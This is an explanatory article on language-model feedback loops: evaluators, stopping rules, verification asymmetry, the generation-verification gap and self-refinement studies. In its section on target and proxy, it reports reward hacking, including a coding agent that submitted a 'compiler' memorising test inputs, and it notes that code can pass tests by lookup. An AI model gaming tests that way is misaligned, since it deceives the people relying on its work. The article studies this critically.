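# Feedback loops in which a language model improves its own outputs, and who builds them

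## The parts of a feedback loop

In a language model feedback loop, a model writes an answer, something evaluates the answer, and the evaluation changes what the model writes next. Examples include a chatbot that rewrites an essay after criticism and a training run in which a company rewards a model for solving millions of mathematics problems. Research on these loops has grown quickly. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 papers on AI systems that take part in their own improvement, 74% of them from 2026.

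A language model's weights, a very large set of numbers, determine how probable each possible continuation of a text is. The model writes by sampling from those probabilities, so the same request can produce a good answer once and a bad one the next time, and the sampling doesn't indicate which is which. In *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models*, Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026) write this as drawing an output z from p_θ(z | v), where v is the task and θ stands for the weights. The model has no feedback loop by itself. In the loop they study, it then draws a revised output z′ from p_θ(z′ | v, z, x), where x is feedback on the first output. The second draw uses the same weights, but its input also includes the first output and the feedback.

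Every loop has a generator, the model that produces the answers, and an evaluator, which is anything that turns an answer into a signal of quality: a program, another model or a person. It also needs a rule for using the signal, which can be returned to the generator as text, used to pick the best of several answers, or used to retrain the model. Finally, it needs a rule for when to stop. People who build loops for coding agents (models that edit files and run programs on their own) often count more parts. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (Macedo, 2026) adds a trigger that starts the loop and a memory that carries notes from one round to the next.

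### Two rounds with one function

Suppose a programmer wants a function that returns the median of a list of numbers. The median is the middle value when the numbers are sorted, or the average of the two middle values if the list has an even length. The programmer writes five tests, each pairing an input with its correct answer, and asks a model to write the function.

| Input | Correct answer | First attempt returns | Second attempt returns |
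|---|---|---|---|
| [7] | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| [1, 2, 3] | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| [4, 4, 4, 4] | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| [9, 1, 5] | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| [1, 2, 3, 4] | 2.5 | 3 | 2.5 |

In the first round, the generator tries to write a function that finds the median of a list, but the function just returns the number in the middle position. The evaluator, a test program, runs it and finds that three tests pass and two fail. The rule for using this signal is to paste the failures into the next prompt, so the generator now sees the task, its own code, and the fact that [9, 1, 5] returned 1 instead of 5. In the second round, it writes a version that sorts the list first and averages the two middle numbers if the list has an even length. All five tests pass and the loop stops.

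*Falsification, Not Exposure* (İşcan, 2026) describes this exchange in terms borrowed from the philosopher Karl Popper, with the program as a conjecture and the failing test as an executable counterexample to it. This seems a good way to explain why the second prompt was more useful than the first. Running the code produced a specific fact that the generator did not have when it wrote the program. A bare score of three out of five would not have identified the fault, and a request to "check your work" would have added no new fact. But the second attempt might have succeeded just because it was another draw, so İşcan compares repair with new attempts that start from scratch.

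### When to stop

A loop can stop when an output passes five checks out of five. Many tasks have no such clear stopping point, so builders tend to set a fixed number of rounds. *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (2026) discusses the weakness of this approach in a loop where one model drafts and another criticises. With a fixed count, the loop keeps running after an easy task is finished and may stop in the middle of a hard one, regardless of whether the last three drafts were much the same. The paper proposes measuring how much each draft's meaning has changed from the previous one instead.

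Current coding tools often combine a goal with a limit. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* describes a command in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, that lets the user set a condition, such as a web page reaching an automated quality score of 90, and a limit, such as five tries. Each time the working model tries to finish, a separate evaluator model checks the condition and sends the working model back to work if it isn't met. Macedo also recommends that the builder name the ways a loop can end (success, nothing to do, blocked, stalled, exhausted), so that an error or a spent budget is never mistaken for success.

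Hammar and colleagues treat the decision as a matter of cost. Let x be the best score so far, between 0 and 1, let c be the price of another round, and let β be what a perfect score is worth to the user. The value of the loop after k rounds is then

Vₖ(x) = max{ βx, −c + E[Vₖ₊₁(x′)] }

where x′ is the best score after one more round and E denotes the expected value. The first term is what the user gets by stopping now. The second is what the user can expect by paying for another round and choosing well afterwards. With only one round left, this comes down to continuing if the expected rise in the score exceeds c/β. At a cent a round, and with a perfect score worth 20 cents, another round makes sense only if it should raise the score by more than 0.05.

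Hammar and colleagues ran three inexpensive models on 50 programming tasks for ten rounds each. Code that failed its tests scored zero, and code that passed scored higher the less time and memory it used. Most of the improvement came in the first three or four rounds, while the cost grew roughly linearly. The exact number of rounds is probably specific to those models and short tasks, but diminishing returns at a steady cost per round are a more general reason to limit the number of rounds.

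### What remains afterwards

The median loop improved the function but did not change the model's weights. If the programmer makes the same request in a new session, the model may well make the same first mistake.

Other loops update the weights. A company might collect many attempts at the median function and thousands of other functions, run tests on them all, and adjust the weights to make the passing attempts more probable. Nobody needs to revise any individual answer. The resulting model writes better functions on the first try, for every user, even without tests. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction between refinement at the time of answering, which leaves the parameters alone, and optimisation of the model, which changes them. If the tests rewarded a bad habit, that habit also stays in the weights.

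In a middle case, the model's weights stay frozen but information accumulates outside them. Gallego (2026), in *Distilling Feedback into Memory-as-a-Tool*, calls ordinary refinement "ephemeral" because the lesson in a critique is lost when the conversation ends. Gallego let models write these lessons into files and consult them before later tasks, most of which were open-ended writing. After two rounds of feedback, the models with notes matched or exceeded the scores of models that criticised and rewrote every answer, at a lower cost. Over a sequence of twelve mixed tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.78 with notes and feedback and 0.52 without. Because the weights don't change, deleting the files would remove the gain.

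Chen and colleagues classify methods used during deployment by how long their effects last. A refined answer lasts for one episode. Weight updates made while a system is in use typically last for a session. Changes to the prompts, tools and stored instructions around the model can accumulate indefinitely, and a faulty instruction in a shared library will spread to everyone who loads the library.

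### Target and proxy

The second version of the median function passed every test, but no test checked the list after the function ran, so the function might sort the programmer's own list instead of a copy. If the list held daily temperatures in date order, the temperatures would no longer match their dates, and the rest of the program would go on using them.

The programmer's target is a function that works inside the program, but the loop optimises a proxy for it, the score on the five tests. Chen and colleagues define self-improvement relative to such a measure, so that "better" means better as "defined by some evaluator". The version that scrambles the list and the version that sorts a copy have the same score, so extra rounds will not favour the correct one. A function that merely looked up the five inputs in a table would also score full marks. The loop approaches what the programmer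 wants only to the extent that the tests capture it. In Hammar's loop, which always keeps the best-scoring version so far, the quality can fall even though the score cannot.

Larger programs leave more room for the proxy and the target to diverge. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) uses visible tests that check each feature of a program separately as the proxy, and hidden tests that combine the same features as a stand-in for the target. Every leading coding agent came close to full marks on the visible tests but still failed some of the hidden ones. One submitted a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorised the test inputs. This is an example of reward hacking, which means raising the proxy score in ways that do not serve the target.

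### How far to trust the signal

Evaluators differ in how closely their signals follow the target. In their July 2026 survey, Chen and colleagues rank the main kinds from most to least reliable. These include judges, which are language models prompted to grade or compare answers, and reward models, which are language models trained on human comparisons to predict which answer people would prefer.

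| Signal | Applied to the median function | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof checker | A program checks a proof that the function is correct for every list | The formal statement may not express what people meant |
| Tests and execution | A program runs the function on chosen inputs | Other inputs, or side effects, may go unexamined |
| Learned judges and reward models | A model reads the code and grades it | The grade is limited by that model's competence, and answers can come to exploit its tastes |
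| The model's own confidence | The generator estimates how likely it is to be right | A confident mistake gets a high mark |

However, confidence scores cover far more tasks than formal proofs do, because a model can attach a confidence to any answer and very few of the things people ask for come with a formal proof.

Even with a formal proof checker, the proxy can differ from the target. Lean, a widely used checker, accepts a proof only if it establishes a particular formal statement, but someone has to write that statement and can get it wrong. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) audited five collections of Lean problems and their variants. Automatic checks produced 4,833 findings, including 398 with a mechanical certificate that something was wrong, such as a counterexample to the supposed theorem. The total includes mere warnings and counts overlapping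 copies, so it is not an error rate. A small detail can make a statement that looks right mean something else. For example, subtraction on Lean's natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0.

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers by one of its models, around 45% of them with Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematicians learning Lean, argues that such code is an important signal, provided that readers first run some tests on it. The mathematics blogger theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes the post's finding that for around 38 of the 290 theorems that came with code, the code did not even state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did. In the code for a paper on Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, the headline theorem was one of the paper's corollaries. A reader who assumed that "checked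 in Lean" covered the conjecture would have mistaken the proxy for the target.

The ordering is a rule of thumb. Chen and colleagues call it "a qualitative pattern" and "not a measured law". In the papers they read, the systems with the strongest demonstrated improvement tended to use signals from the top of the list, but they did not measure the signals on a common scale. Mathematics and code also differ from essays in more ways than how easily a program can check them, and the survey suggests that researchers may publish more where checking is easy. A careless set of tests could easily be worse than a careful judge. Still, people who build loops also tend to favour signals from the top of the list. Macedo classified fifty loops from a public catalogue by hand and found that 70% relied mainly on deterministic or rule-based checks and 22% on a model's judgement.

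### Three jobs

Someone has to choose the target. Before an evaluator can check the median function, someone must decide what it should return for an empty list and whether it may change the original list. Chen and colleagues stress that their ordering ranks signals for a given target and cannot show whether the target is worth pursuing. Even with an excellent evaluator, a loop can run for months on a question that no longer matters.

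Somebody also has to build the evaluator by writing the tests, prompting the judge or collecting human comparisons. Drawing on practitioners' accounts, Macedo considers this the hard part of the work, harder than wording the instructions.

Someone also has to check that the evaluator and the target still agree, which takes evidence from outside the score that the loop is optimising. In the *AI4SLT* (2026) project, which used AI to formalise statistical learning theory in Lean, three wrongly formulated statements survived several rounds of the AI's own review. The agent kept restructuring its unfinished proofs, and a human found the fault by constructing counterexamples to the statements. Models now do part of all three jobs, including this one. Chen and colleagues describe an automated system that was retraining a language model when its internal score began to reach new highs while an external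 score stayed flat. The system changed its search policy to count a high internal score against a candidate, which it could do because it had the external score for comparison.

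## Deciding whether a task can be checked

Anyone building a loop first has to decide whether something can tell good answers from bad ones quickly enough to do it many times. Some tasks are easy to check. A sudoku can take half an hour to solve, but anyone can check a finished grid in about a minute. The AI researcher Jason Wei calls this difference the asymmetry of verification. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, a July 2025 post, Wei proposes as a "verifier's law" that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to solve it, and predicts that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify.

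For other tasks, checking an answer is as hard as producing it, or harder. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. Testing a diet of only bison and broccoli, one of Wei's examples, takes years, although someone can propose it in seconds.

### Two checklists

Wei lists five conditions that make a task easy to train on. In November 2025, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave a list of three. The table applies both lists to a sudoku, a legal memo on whether a landlord must return a tenant's deposit, and a short story.

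| Condition | Sudoku | Legal memo | Short story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei: everyone agrees what a good answer is | Yes | On whether a cited case exists, but not always on the conclusion | No |
| Wei: a check takes seconds | Yes | For citations only | With a judge model, but not with human readers |
| Wei: many checks can run at once | Yes | For citations only | With a judge model |
| Wei: the check follows quality closely | Yes | Well for citations, less well for legal reasoning | Poorly, since tastes differ |
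| Wei: answers can be ranked by quality | A grid is right or wrong, but success rates can be averaged | Roughly | Each reader can rank stories, but the rankings differ |
| Karpathy: resettable (a new attempt can start afresh) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Karpathy: efficient (many attempts are affordable) | Yes | Yes, unless a lawyer reads every draft | Yes, unless people read every draft |
| Karpathy: rewardable (an automatic process can score any attempt) | Yes | In part | Only through a proxy |

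Karpathy's first two conditions concern the attempts rather than the answers. A model can draft the same memo a thousand times but can't repeat a real court hearing, so a loop for courtroom advocacy would first need a simulated court. A program can look up the facts in the memo, but lawyers may dispute its conclusion. Readers have no agreed standard for judging the story, and more careful checking would not supply one.

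As evidence for the law, Wei points out that most benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them. But Wei also notes that a benchmark that was hard to verify would struggle to become popular. Benchmarks are therefore a biased sample of tasks, and their results don't show how AI would have done on the tasks researchers left out. The law is also about training, which needs a great many graded attempts, whereas someone who wants a single good memo can pay a lawyer to read three drafts.

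O'Reilly's *Software 2.0 Means Verifiable AI* quotes Karpathy's summary that the new kind of software "easily automates what you can verify", but warns that verification might be harder than training the models.

### Measuring the generation-verification gap

When a task has no answer key or test program, the cheapest evaluator is often the generator itself. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, defined a way to measure whether its grading helps. Let u(x, y) be the true quality of answer y to question x, for example 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. The average quality of a generator f is

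J(f) = E[u(x, y)]

over questions x and answers y drawn from f. A verifier g gives each answer a score û_g(x, y), and a function w turns the score into a weight. The simplest choice is a weight of 1 for scores above a threshold and 0 for the rest, which amounts to a filter. The reweighted generator, written f[w(û_g)], produces each answer with a probability proportional to f(y | x) · w(û_g(x, y)). The generation-verification gap is the improvement that results:

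gap(f, g) = J(f[w(û_g)]) − J(f)

If f and g are the same model, the gap is how much the model's answers improve when it filters them using its own verification. For a single question, the gap equals the covariance of w and u divided by the average of w. It is positive when answers with more weight are more often correct. It is zero when the answers are all correct or all wrong, because filtering cannot change the share that are correct.

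A generator that is already 99% accurate can gain at most one percentage point. Song and colleagues therefore also define a relative gap, which divides the improvement on each question by the maximum possible improvement and averages the results.

A builder can estimate the gap before building anything, using a sample of questions with known answers. Suppose a model answers 100 questions eight times each and then scores every answer from 1 to 10 without seeing the key. The builder keeps the two top-scored answers to each question. The numbers here are invented:

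| | Answers | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All answers | 800 | 480 | 60% |
| Two top-scored answers per question | 200 | 150 | 75% |

The gap is 15 percentage points, out of a possible 40. If only 120 of the 200 kept answers had been correct, the gap would have been zero and the 800 gradings would have been useless. With 100 questions, a gap of two or three points could easily be due to chance.

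The verifier's accuracy is a poor substitute for this measurement. If a generator is right 90% of the time, a verifier that accepts every answer is also right 90% of the time, but its gap is zero. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) suggests an estimate that is easier to compute because it needs only one round of grading. This estimate, called verifier gain, is the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the share of all answers that are correct. Across 144 generator-verifier pairs, it predicted the benefit of drawing new answers until the verifier accepted one, and did so more accurately with a limit of ten attempts than with three.

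However, pooling the answers to different questions can exaggerate the benefit of filtering. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that a model answers an easy question correctly eight times out of eight and a hard one twice out of eight. A filter keeps all the easy answers and two of the hard ones at random. On average, this raises the share of correct answers from 62.5% to 85% without changing the accuracy on either question. Keeping the same number of answers for each question avoids this problem.

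### How the gap varies

Song and colleagues drew 128 answers per question from Qwen, Llama and Yi base models, which are trained to predict text but not to act as assistants. On mathematics problems, the smallest models gained nothing from nearly all methods of grading their own answers. Among larger models, the relative gap grew with the amount of computation used in training, provided the model reasoned in writing before giving a score. The absolute gap showed no such trend.

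The grading method also mattered. Filtering failed to help some medium-sized models when an answer's score was the probability that a model would label it "Correct". Grading with written reasoning was more dependable. The methods made different mistakes, so combining them helped. For Qwen-2 72B, three methods used separately gave gaps of 2.1 to 2.5 points, and keeping only the answers that passed all three gave a gap of 3.7 points.

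The gap was below one point for every model on trivia questions. Qwen-2 72B solved 9% of four-by-four sudokus unaided, and the filter added 17 points, but the smaller Qwen-2 models gained nothing. A few lines of code can check such a grid perfectly. A task that code can check easily may still be too hard for a particular model to check, so builders should use a program wherever one can do the job.

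Those models are now several generations old. Lu and colleagues tested 37 models on nine tasks and found that newer reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, gained almost nothing from grading their own answers. They suggest that these models already check their work while answering. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of outputs from Qwen3 models and 73% from DeepSeek models, but only 1–2% from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. Counting phrases is a crude test because a model can write "let me check" without the check affecting its answer. Lu and colleagues also found that verifiers accept more wrong answers when those answers resemble their own, which would hurt self-grading most. They recommend using a verifier from a different model family.

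A better generator is not necessarily a better verifier. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, trained three small models on mathematics problems, either to solve them or only to judge their own solutions. They then tested how well each model judged solutions by another model:

| Model | Before training | Trained to solve | Trained to judge itself |
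|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Training to solve problems made the largest model better at judging, had no effect on the smallest and made the middle one worse. Training to judge also taught the models to solve problems. The largest averaged 38.4% on six sets of problems after training to judge, compared with 38.9% after training to solve. It is unclear whether these results hold for much larger models or outside mathematics, but a builder who replaces or retrains the generator should measure the gap again. In experiments by Song and colleagues, the gap fell to almost zero after two or three rounds of training on filtered answers.

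Strong models can still find some of their own errors in difficult work. In *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), human experts spent over 500 hours grading 1,860 steps of olympiad-level solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. On most problems, each model judged a larger share of its own steps correctly than it had written correctly. Exceeding that share is a weak test, because a verifier that accepts every step will match it exactly. Weaker verifiers came close to accepting every step.

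For factual questions, recent work complicates the finding that there is no gap. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught eight open models invented facts and found that the models learned to recognise a correct answer before they could produce it. GPT 5.4 showed a similar pattern with basketball scores from around 2013. It gave the right score about 50% of the time, accepted the right score when proposed 80% of the time, and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time. If two people propose different scores and one is right, GPT 5.4 will accept only the right one in about 0.80 × 0.88 = 70% of cases.

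The results probably differ partly because the tests differ. Davidson and colleagues supplied the right answer for the model to recognise, while a filter on the model's own answers can only keep a right answer that the model has already produced. The gap was small for rarely reported facts, which the models could neither produce nor recognise, and for widely reported ones, which they could both produce and recognise. More reasoning didn't close the gap. After a fact changed, models often kept accepting the old answer as well as the new one, which is a particular risk for a loop that checks current information.

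### Is checking easier than solving?

When an answer is a chain of reasoning, there is good theoretical reason to expect checking it to be easier than generating it. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) treats reasoning as a route through a network in which each link is a valid inference. A generator has to find a route from the premises to the conclusion, while a verifier only has to check the links in the route it receives. With three possible moves at each of ten steps, there are 59,049 routes to search but only ten links to check.

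*Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that people have drawn too broad a conclusion from such cases. NP is a class of problems whose solutions are easy to verify, and most computer scientists believe that some of these problems are hard to solve. This supports the claim that verification is easier than generation only for problems whose solutions are easy to verify. The post's counterexample is writing a program that eventually stops. Such a program is easy to write, but no method can determine, for every program, whether it will stop.

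One commenter replied that people who delegate work don't need to decide every case. If they ask for a pile of sand more than six inches tall and receive one of 6.0000001 inches, they can ask for a taller pile, and if they receive a program they can't understand, they can send it back. Other commenters would require the generator to attach a proof that the program stops, since checking a proof is easy.

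The post's author answered that verification becomes hard when it has to rule out every flaw, especially if someone is searching for flaws the verifier will miss. Reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every mistake. The first commenter countered that a security hole in software is easy to confirm once someone points it out, because the verifier can carry out the attack. Another participant objected that finding and fixing holes one at a time never proves that none are left.

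The counterexample covers tasks where the verifier must judge every answer, even without supporting evidence. Most loops can avoid this by rejecting an unclear answer and sampling another, but not when the goal is the absence of any flaw, as with secure software. The worry about an adversary also applies to training, even if nothing intends to deceive the verifier, because training makes whatever the verifier accepts more likely, including wrong answers.

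The same author's later post, *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, traces a wider disagreement with the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano to this question. If checking is generally easy, people can delegate almost any kind of work and inspect the results, but if it isn't, they may receive bad work without noticing.

### Making a task easier to check

Preparation can turn a slow check into a fast one. Wei's examples are an answer key for a mathematics competition and test cases for a programming problem. If writing the tests takes two hours and reading one version of the code takes ten minutes (invented figures), the tests start saving time after twelve versions.

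*Rethinking Verifiability* separates problems that come with a usable check, such as a coding task with tests, from problems that people can check only with privileged information, such as the known answers to old competition questions. A builder can use those answers to train a model or to measure the gap, but nobody has an answer key for a new question from a user.

Builders can also make an answer easier to check by checking its properties separately. Cunningham (2025) predicts in *LLM verification* that documents will come with a checklist of properties that language models have verified, such as accurate facts, consistent logic, a novel central idea and readable prose. For the memo about the deposit, a program could confirm that each cited case exists and a judge model could compare each claim with its source, which would leave the lawyer more time for the argument. For the short story,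 a judge model could look for contradictions in the plot, but that wouldn't show whether the story is dull.

The generator can help make its own output easier to check. *Catch It Where It Happens* (2026) proposes training models to state intermediate claims that a checker can test with little compute, even when the final answer doesn't need them. A legal memo could quote the sentence of the statute or judgment that supports each claim, much as the LessWrong commenters wanted a proof to accompany each program. The loop could then reject any memo with a missing or inaccurate quotation before a lawyer read it, but it would still accept a memo that left out the one case favouring the other side.

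## Asking a model to criticise and rewrite its own answer

To revise an answer, a model must find what is wrong with it and write something better, whereas filtering only requires the model to pick out its better answers. The simplest way to attempt revision is to ask the model that wrote the answer to criticise and rewrite it. This is called self-refinement if the model receives no outside information, such as a test result or a reader's comment. In guided refinement, the model is first told what is wrong.

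### The Self-Refine procedure

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, described a version that later studies often use as their starting point. One model M does all the work, with a different prompt for each step. If x is the task and ‖ means joining texts together, the steps are:

y₀ = M(p_gen ‖ x)

fb_t = M(p_fb ‖ x ‖ y_t)

y_{t+1} = M(p_refine ‖ x ‖ y₀ ‖ fb₀ ‖ … ‖ y_t ‖ fb_t)

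The model writes a first answer, y₀, using the prompt p_gen. It then gives feedback on the current answer using p_fb and writes a new version using p_refine. The input for each rewrite includes every earlier version and the feedback on it, to discourage the model from repeating mistakes. Each prompt also contains a few examples. The examples of feedback identify a particular phrase or line and propose a change to it. The loop stops after a fixed number of rounds or when the feedback contains a stopping signal, such as a high enough score. Madaan and colleagues allowed at most four rounds.

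In one example, the model has to write code that adds up the whole numbers from 1 to N. Its first version adds them one at a time in a loop. Its feedback is that this is slow and that the formula n(n + 1)/2 would be better, so the second version uses the formula. For N = 1,000, this replaces about a thousand additions with three operations. Both versions return the correct total, so a test that only compared totals would not have revealed the inefficiency.

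The results for GPT-4, then one of the strongest models, varied widely by task:

| Task | GPT-4 alone | With Self-Refine |
|---|---|---|
| Replying in a dialogue | 25.4 | 74.6 |
| Reversing the sentiment of a text | 3.8 | 36.2 |
| Writing a text that uses 20–30 given words | 15.0 | 45.0 |
| Making code more readable | 27.4 | 56.2 |
| Inventing acronyms | 30.4 | 56.0 |
| Making code faster | 27.3 | 36.0 |
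| School mathematics | 92.9 | 93.1 |

The dialogue, sentiment and acronym scores show how often judges preferred each version to the other, so they don't measure how much quality rose on a fixed scale.

Mathematics scores barely improved because the models' feedback rarely identified mistakes. For 94% of the mathematics answers, ChatGPT's feedback was that everything looked good. The gain rose above five points when an outside source indicated whether the answer was wrong. Madaan and colleagues also read 35 failed revisions of mathematics and code. The feedback mislocated the error in 33% of them and proposed an unsuitable fix in 61%. The model misapplied good feedback in only 6%.

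### The dispute over these gains

Huang, Chen and colleagues argued in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) that much of the reported progress came from how researchers had set up their experiments. Some earlier studies had used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising. Such a loop revises only wrong answers, so it cannot spoil a correct one. With this help, GPT-4 rose from 95.5% to 97.5% on a sample from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Without it, GPT-4 fell to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. On multiple-choice questions about common sense, GPT-3.5 fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round. The wrong options often looked relevant, and Huang and colleagues suspect that asking the model to look for problems pushed it towards them.

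Huang and colleagues also objected to Self-Refine's opening prompt for the task with 20–30 given words, because it did not clearly tell the model to use all of them. The feedback step then supplied that instruction. When Huang and colleagues put it in the opening prompt, GPT-3.5 scored 81.8% with one call, compared with the 67.0% that Madaan and colleagues had reported after seven calls. Revising these better first answers lowered the score to 75.1%.

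Revision should also be compared with other uses of the same compute, such as generating several independent answers and taking the most common one. Huang and colleagues compared this kind of majority vote with a debate in which copies of GPT-3.5 criticised one another. With nine responses per problem, the debate scored 83.0% on GSM8K and the majority vote scored 88.2%. But majority voting doesn't work for essays or dialogue, and Madaan and colleagues found that people preferred refined outputs to all of four unrefined samples.

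*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) surveyed research up to May 2024. Excluding studies that used answer keys or weak first prompts, it found no major study showing that a model's prompted feedback on its own answers worked in general tasks. It made an exception for answers that split into parts that are easy to check, such as a list of politicians born in New York, where the model can check each name separately. It also found that revision worked with reliable outside feedback or after large-scale training.

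Huang and colleagues limited their conclusion to reasoning. Models may be better at recognising an inappropriate reply than a faulty proof, so revision could still help with safety or style. Kamoi and colleagues found the evidence on safety less convincing, because researchers often hadn't asked the model for a harmless reply in the initial prompt.

### Models can fix faults they do not find

Much of this evidence came from mathematics and short questions, and it predates reasoning models. In *RefineBench*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested revision on 1,000 problems in 11 fields, including mathematics, law and the humanities. Some came from the California bar exam and others from essay questions set by South Korean universities. Each problem has a checklist averaging ten yes-or-no criteria. Models drafted most of the checklists from reference answers, and the researchers corrected them.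 Experts with doctorates considered 96% of 854 sampled criteria appropriate.

Thirty-four models each had five turns, including the first answer. In self-refinement, they received no feedback and could revise or stop. In guided refinement, they were told which criteria their last answer had failed. GPT-4.1 graded the answers, and an answer passed only if it met every criterion.

| Model | First answer | Fifth turn, unaided | Fifth turn, guided |
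|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5% | 31.3% | 94.7% |
| GPT-5 | 27.5% | 29.1% | 79.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7% | 20.8% | 98.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.1% | 7.9% | 91.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.7% | 4.6% | 69.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4% | 1.0% | 30.1% |

When models revised their answers without guidance, Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 1.8 points and no model gained more than 2.6. With guidance, eleven of the 34 models passed 90%, including nine of the eleven proprietary reasoning models. According to the paper's summary, most open-weight models (those anyone can download) with at least 70 billion parameters also passed 90%, but in the detailed results DeepSeek-R1 is the only one of them that did.

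The stronger models could therefore fix many faults they had missed. They had missed them partly because they didn't know the standard. A sound essay can still leave out a point that the examiners wanted. When Lee and colleagues added the complete checklist to the self-refinement setting, Gemini 2.5 Pro's final score rose from 31.3% to 75.8%. The guided scores may also be somewhat inflated, because a criterion drawn from a reference answer can give away part of the solution. A user who only says that the second paragraph is weak will probably see a smaller improvement.

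When the models received feedback on half of the criteria, they fixed those points but struggled with the others. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning shrank by about 70% after the first turn, and by the third it was mostly confirming its previous answer. Results without feedback were generally poor, but law was a partial exception, where Claude Opus 4.1 gained 7.8 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 5.0.

Small models have trouble guiding themselves to the right answer even when they have been shown it. *More Yap Less Meaning* (Igitkhanian and Arakelyan, 2026) tested eight models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on questions they had missed. Each model was given the correct answer, wrote itself a hint that didn't reveal it, and then tried again. Accuracy rose by only 4.4% on average, and longer hints tended to go with smaller gains.

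### Repairs and breakages

A revision can turn a right answer into a wrong one, so its effect depends on how many answers were right to begin with. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, sorted the revisions of 29 open-weight models by whether each answer was right before and after. This gives four possible transitions, shown here for one model on GSM8K and another on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages:

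| | Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K | Llama 3.1 70B on BoolQ |
|---|---|---|
| Right, stayed right | 186 | 2,762 |
| Right, became wrong | 44 | 159 |
| Wrong, became right | 381 | 122 |
| Wrong, stayed wrong | 708 | 227 |
| Recovery rate | 35.0% | 35.0% |
| Harm rate | 19.1% | 5.4% |
| Change in accuracy | +25.5 points | −1.1 points |

The recovery rate is the share of wrong answers that revision repairs, and the harm rate is the share of right answers that it breaks. Both models repaired 35% of their wrong answers. The smaller one broke its right answers more than three times as often and still gained 25 points, because it had few right answers to break. Zhang's formula is:

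change = (1 − initial accuracy) × recovery rate − initial accuracy × harm rate

A model that already answers most questions correctly can lose accuracy by revising, even if it is six times as likely to fix a wrong answer as to break a right one. Suppose revision fixes 30% of wrong answers and breaks 5% of right ones. A model that starts at 60% accuracy gains 0.40 × 30 = 12 points and loses 0.60 × 5 = 3, for a net gain of 9 points. A model that starts at 90% gains 3 points and loses 4.5, for a net loss of 1.5. Revision leaves accuracy unchanged when the starting accuracy equals the fix rate divided by the sum of the two rates, which here is 0.30/0.35, or about 86%.

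Revision lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause, which tests whether a causal claim follows from stated correlations. Some of the large gains may not reflect better reasoning. Llama 3.1 8B's initial score of 17.4% is very low for that model on school mathematics, and Zhang warns that length limits and the method of extracting answers can affect the counts. A second attempt may sometimes have helped only by giving a model another chance to finish or to use the right format.

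### Which tasks benefit

In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested proprietary and open-weight models on tasks that differ in how easily a model can check its answer. In a satisfiability (SAT) problem, the model has to choose true or false for each variable so that a logical formula is true. Finding such values can be hard, but checking them only requires substituting them into the formula. Revision raised Claude Haiku 4.5's score on these problems from 75.6% to 93.6% and Mistral Large's from 34.6% to 65.0%. Revision turned right answers into wrong ones in at most 2.1% of cases.

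The gains were smaller and less consistent on BBEH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. On its multiple-choice questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 12.75% of all answers from wrong to right and 13.25% from right to wrong. Gains tended to be larger on the BBEH subtasks that two judge models had rated easier to verify. In the word game Codenames, a player gives a one-word clue to guide a partner to certain words on the board. Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its clue in about 99% of turns and its score fell, while the other four models improved at least slightly.

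These results suggest that unaided revision works best where a model can check an answer against explicit rules. But a short program could often do this checking more reliably, as with sudokus. Stav and colleagues also didn't compare revision with a vote among several attempts, so they didn't show that revision was the best use of the extra computation.

Self-criticism can lower a model's score even when answers are easy to check. In the Game of 24, a player uses arithmetic to make 24 from four numbers, and anyone can check the result in seconds. *Beyond Output Critique* (Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) reports that one round of Self-Refine lowered DeepSeek-R1's score on the game from 84.7% to 52.0%. Across five kinds of puzzle and mathematics problem, DeepSeek-R1's average score fell from 69% to 61% and o3-mini's from 73% to 70%, while the older GPT-4o's rose from 34% to 36%.

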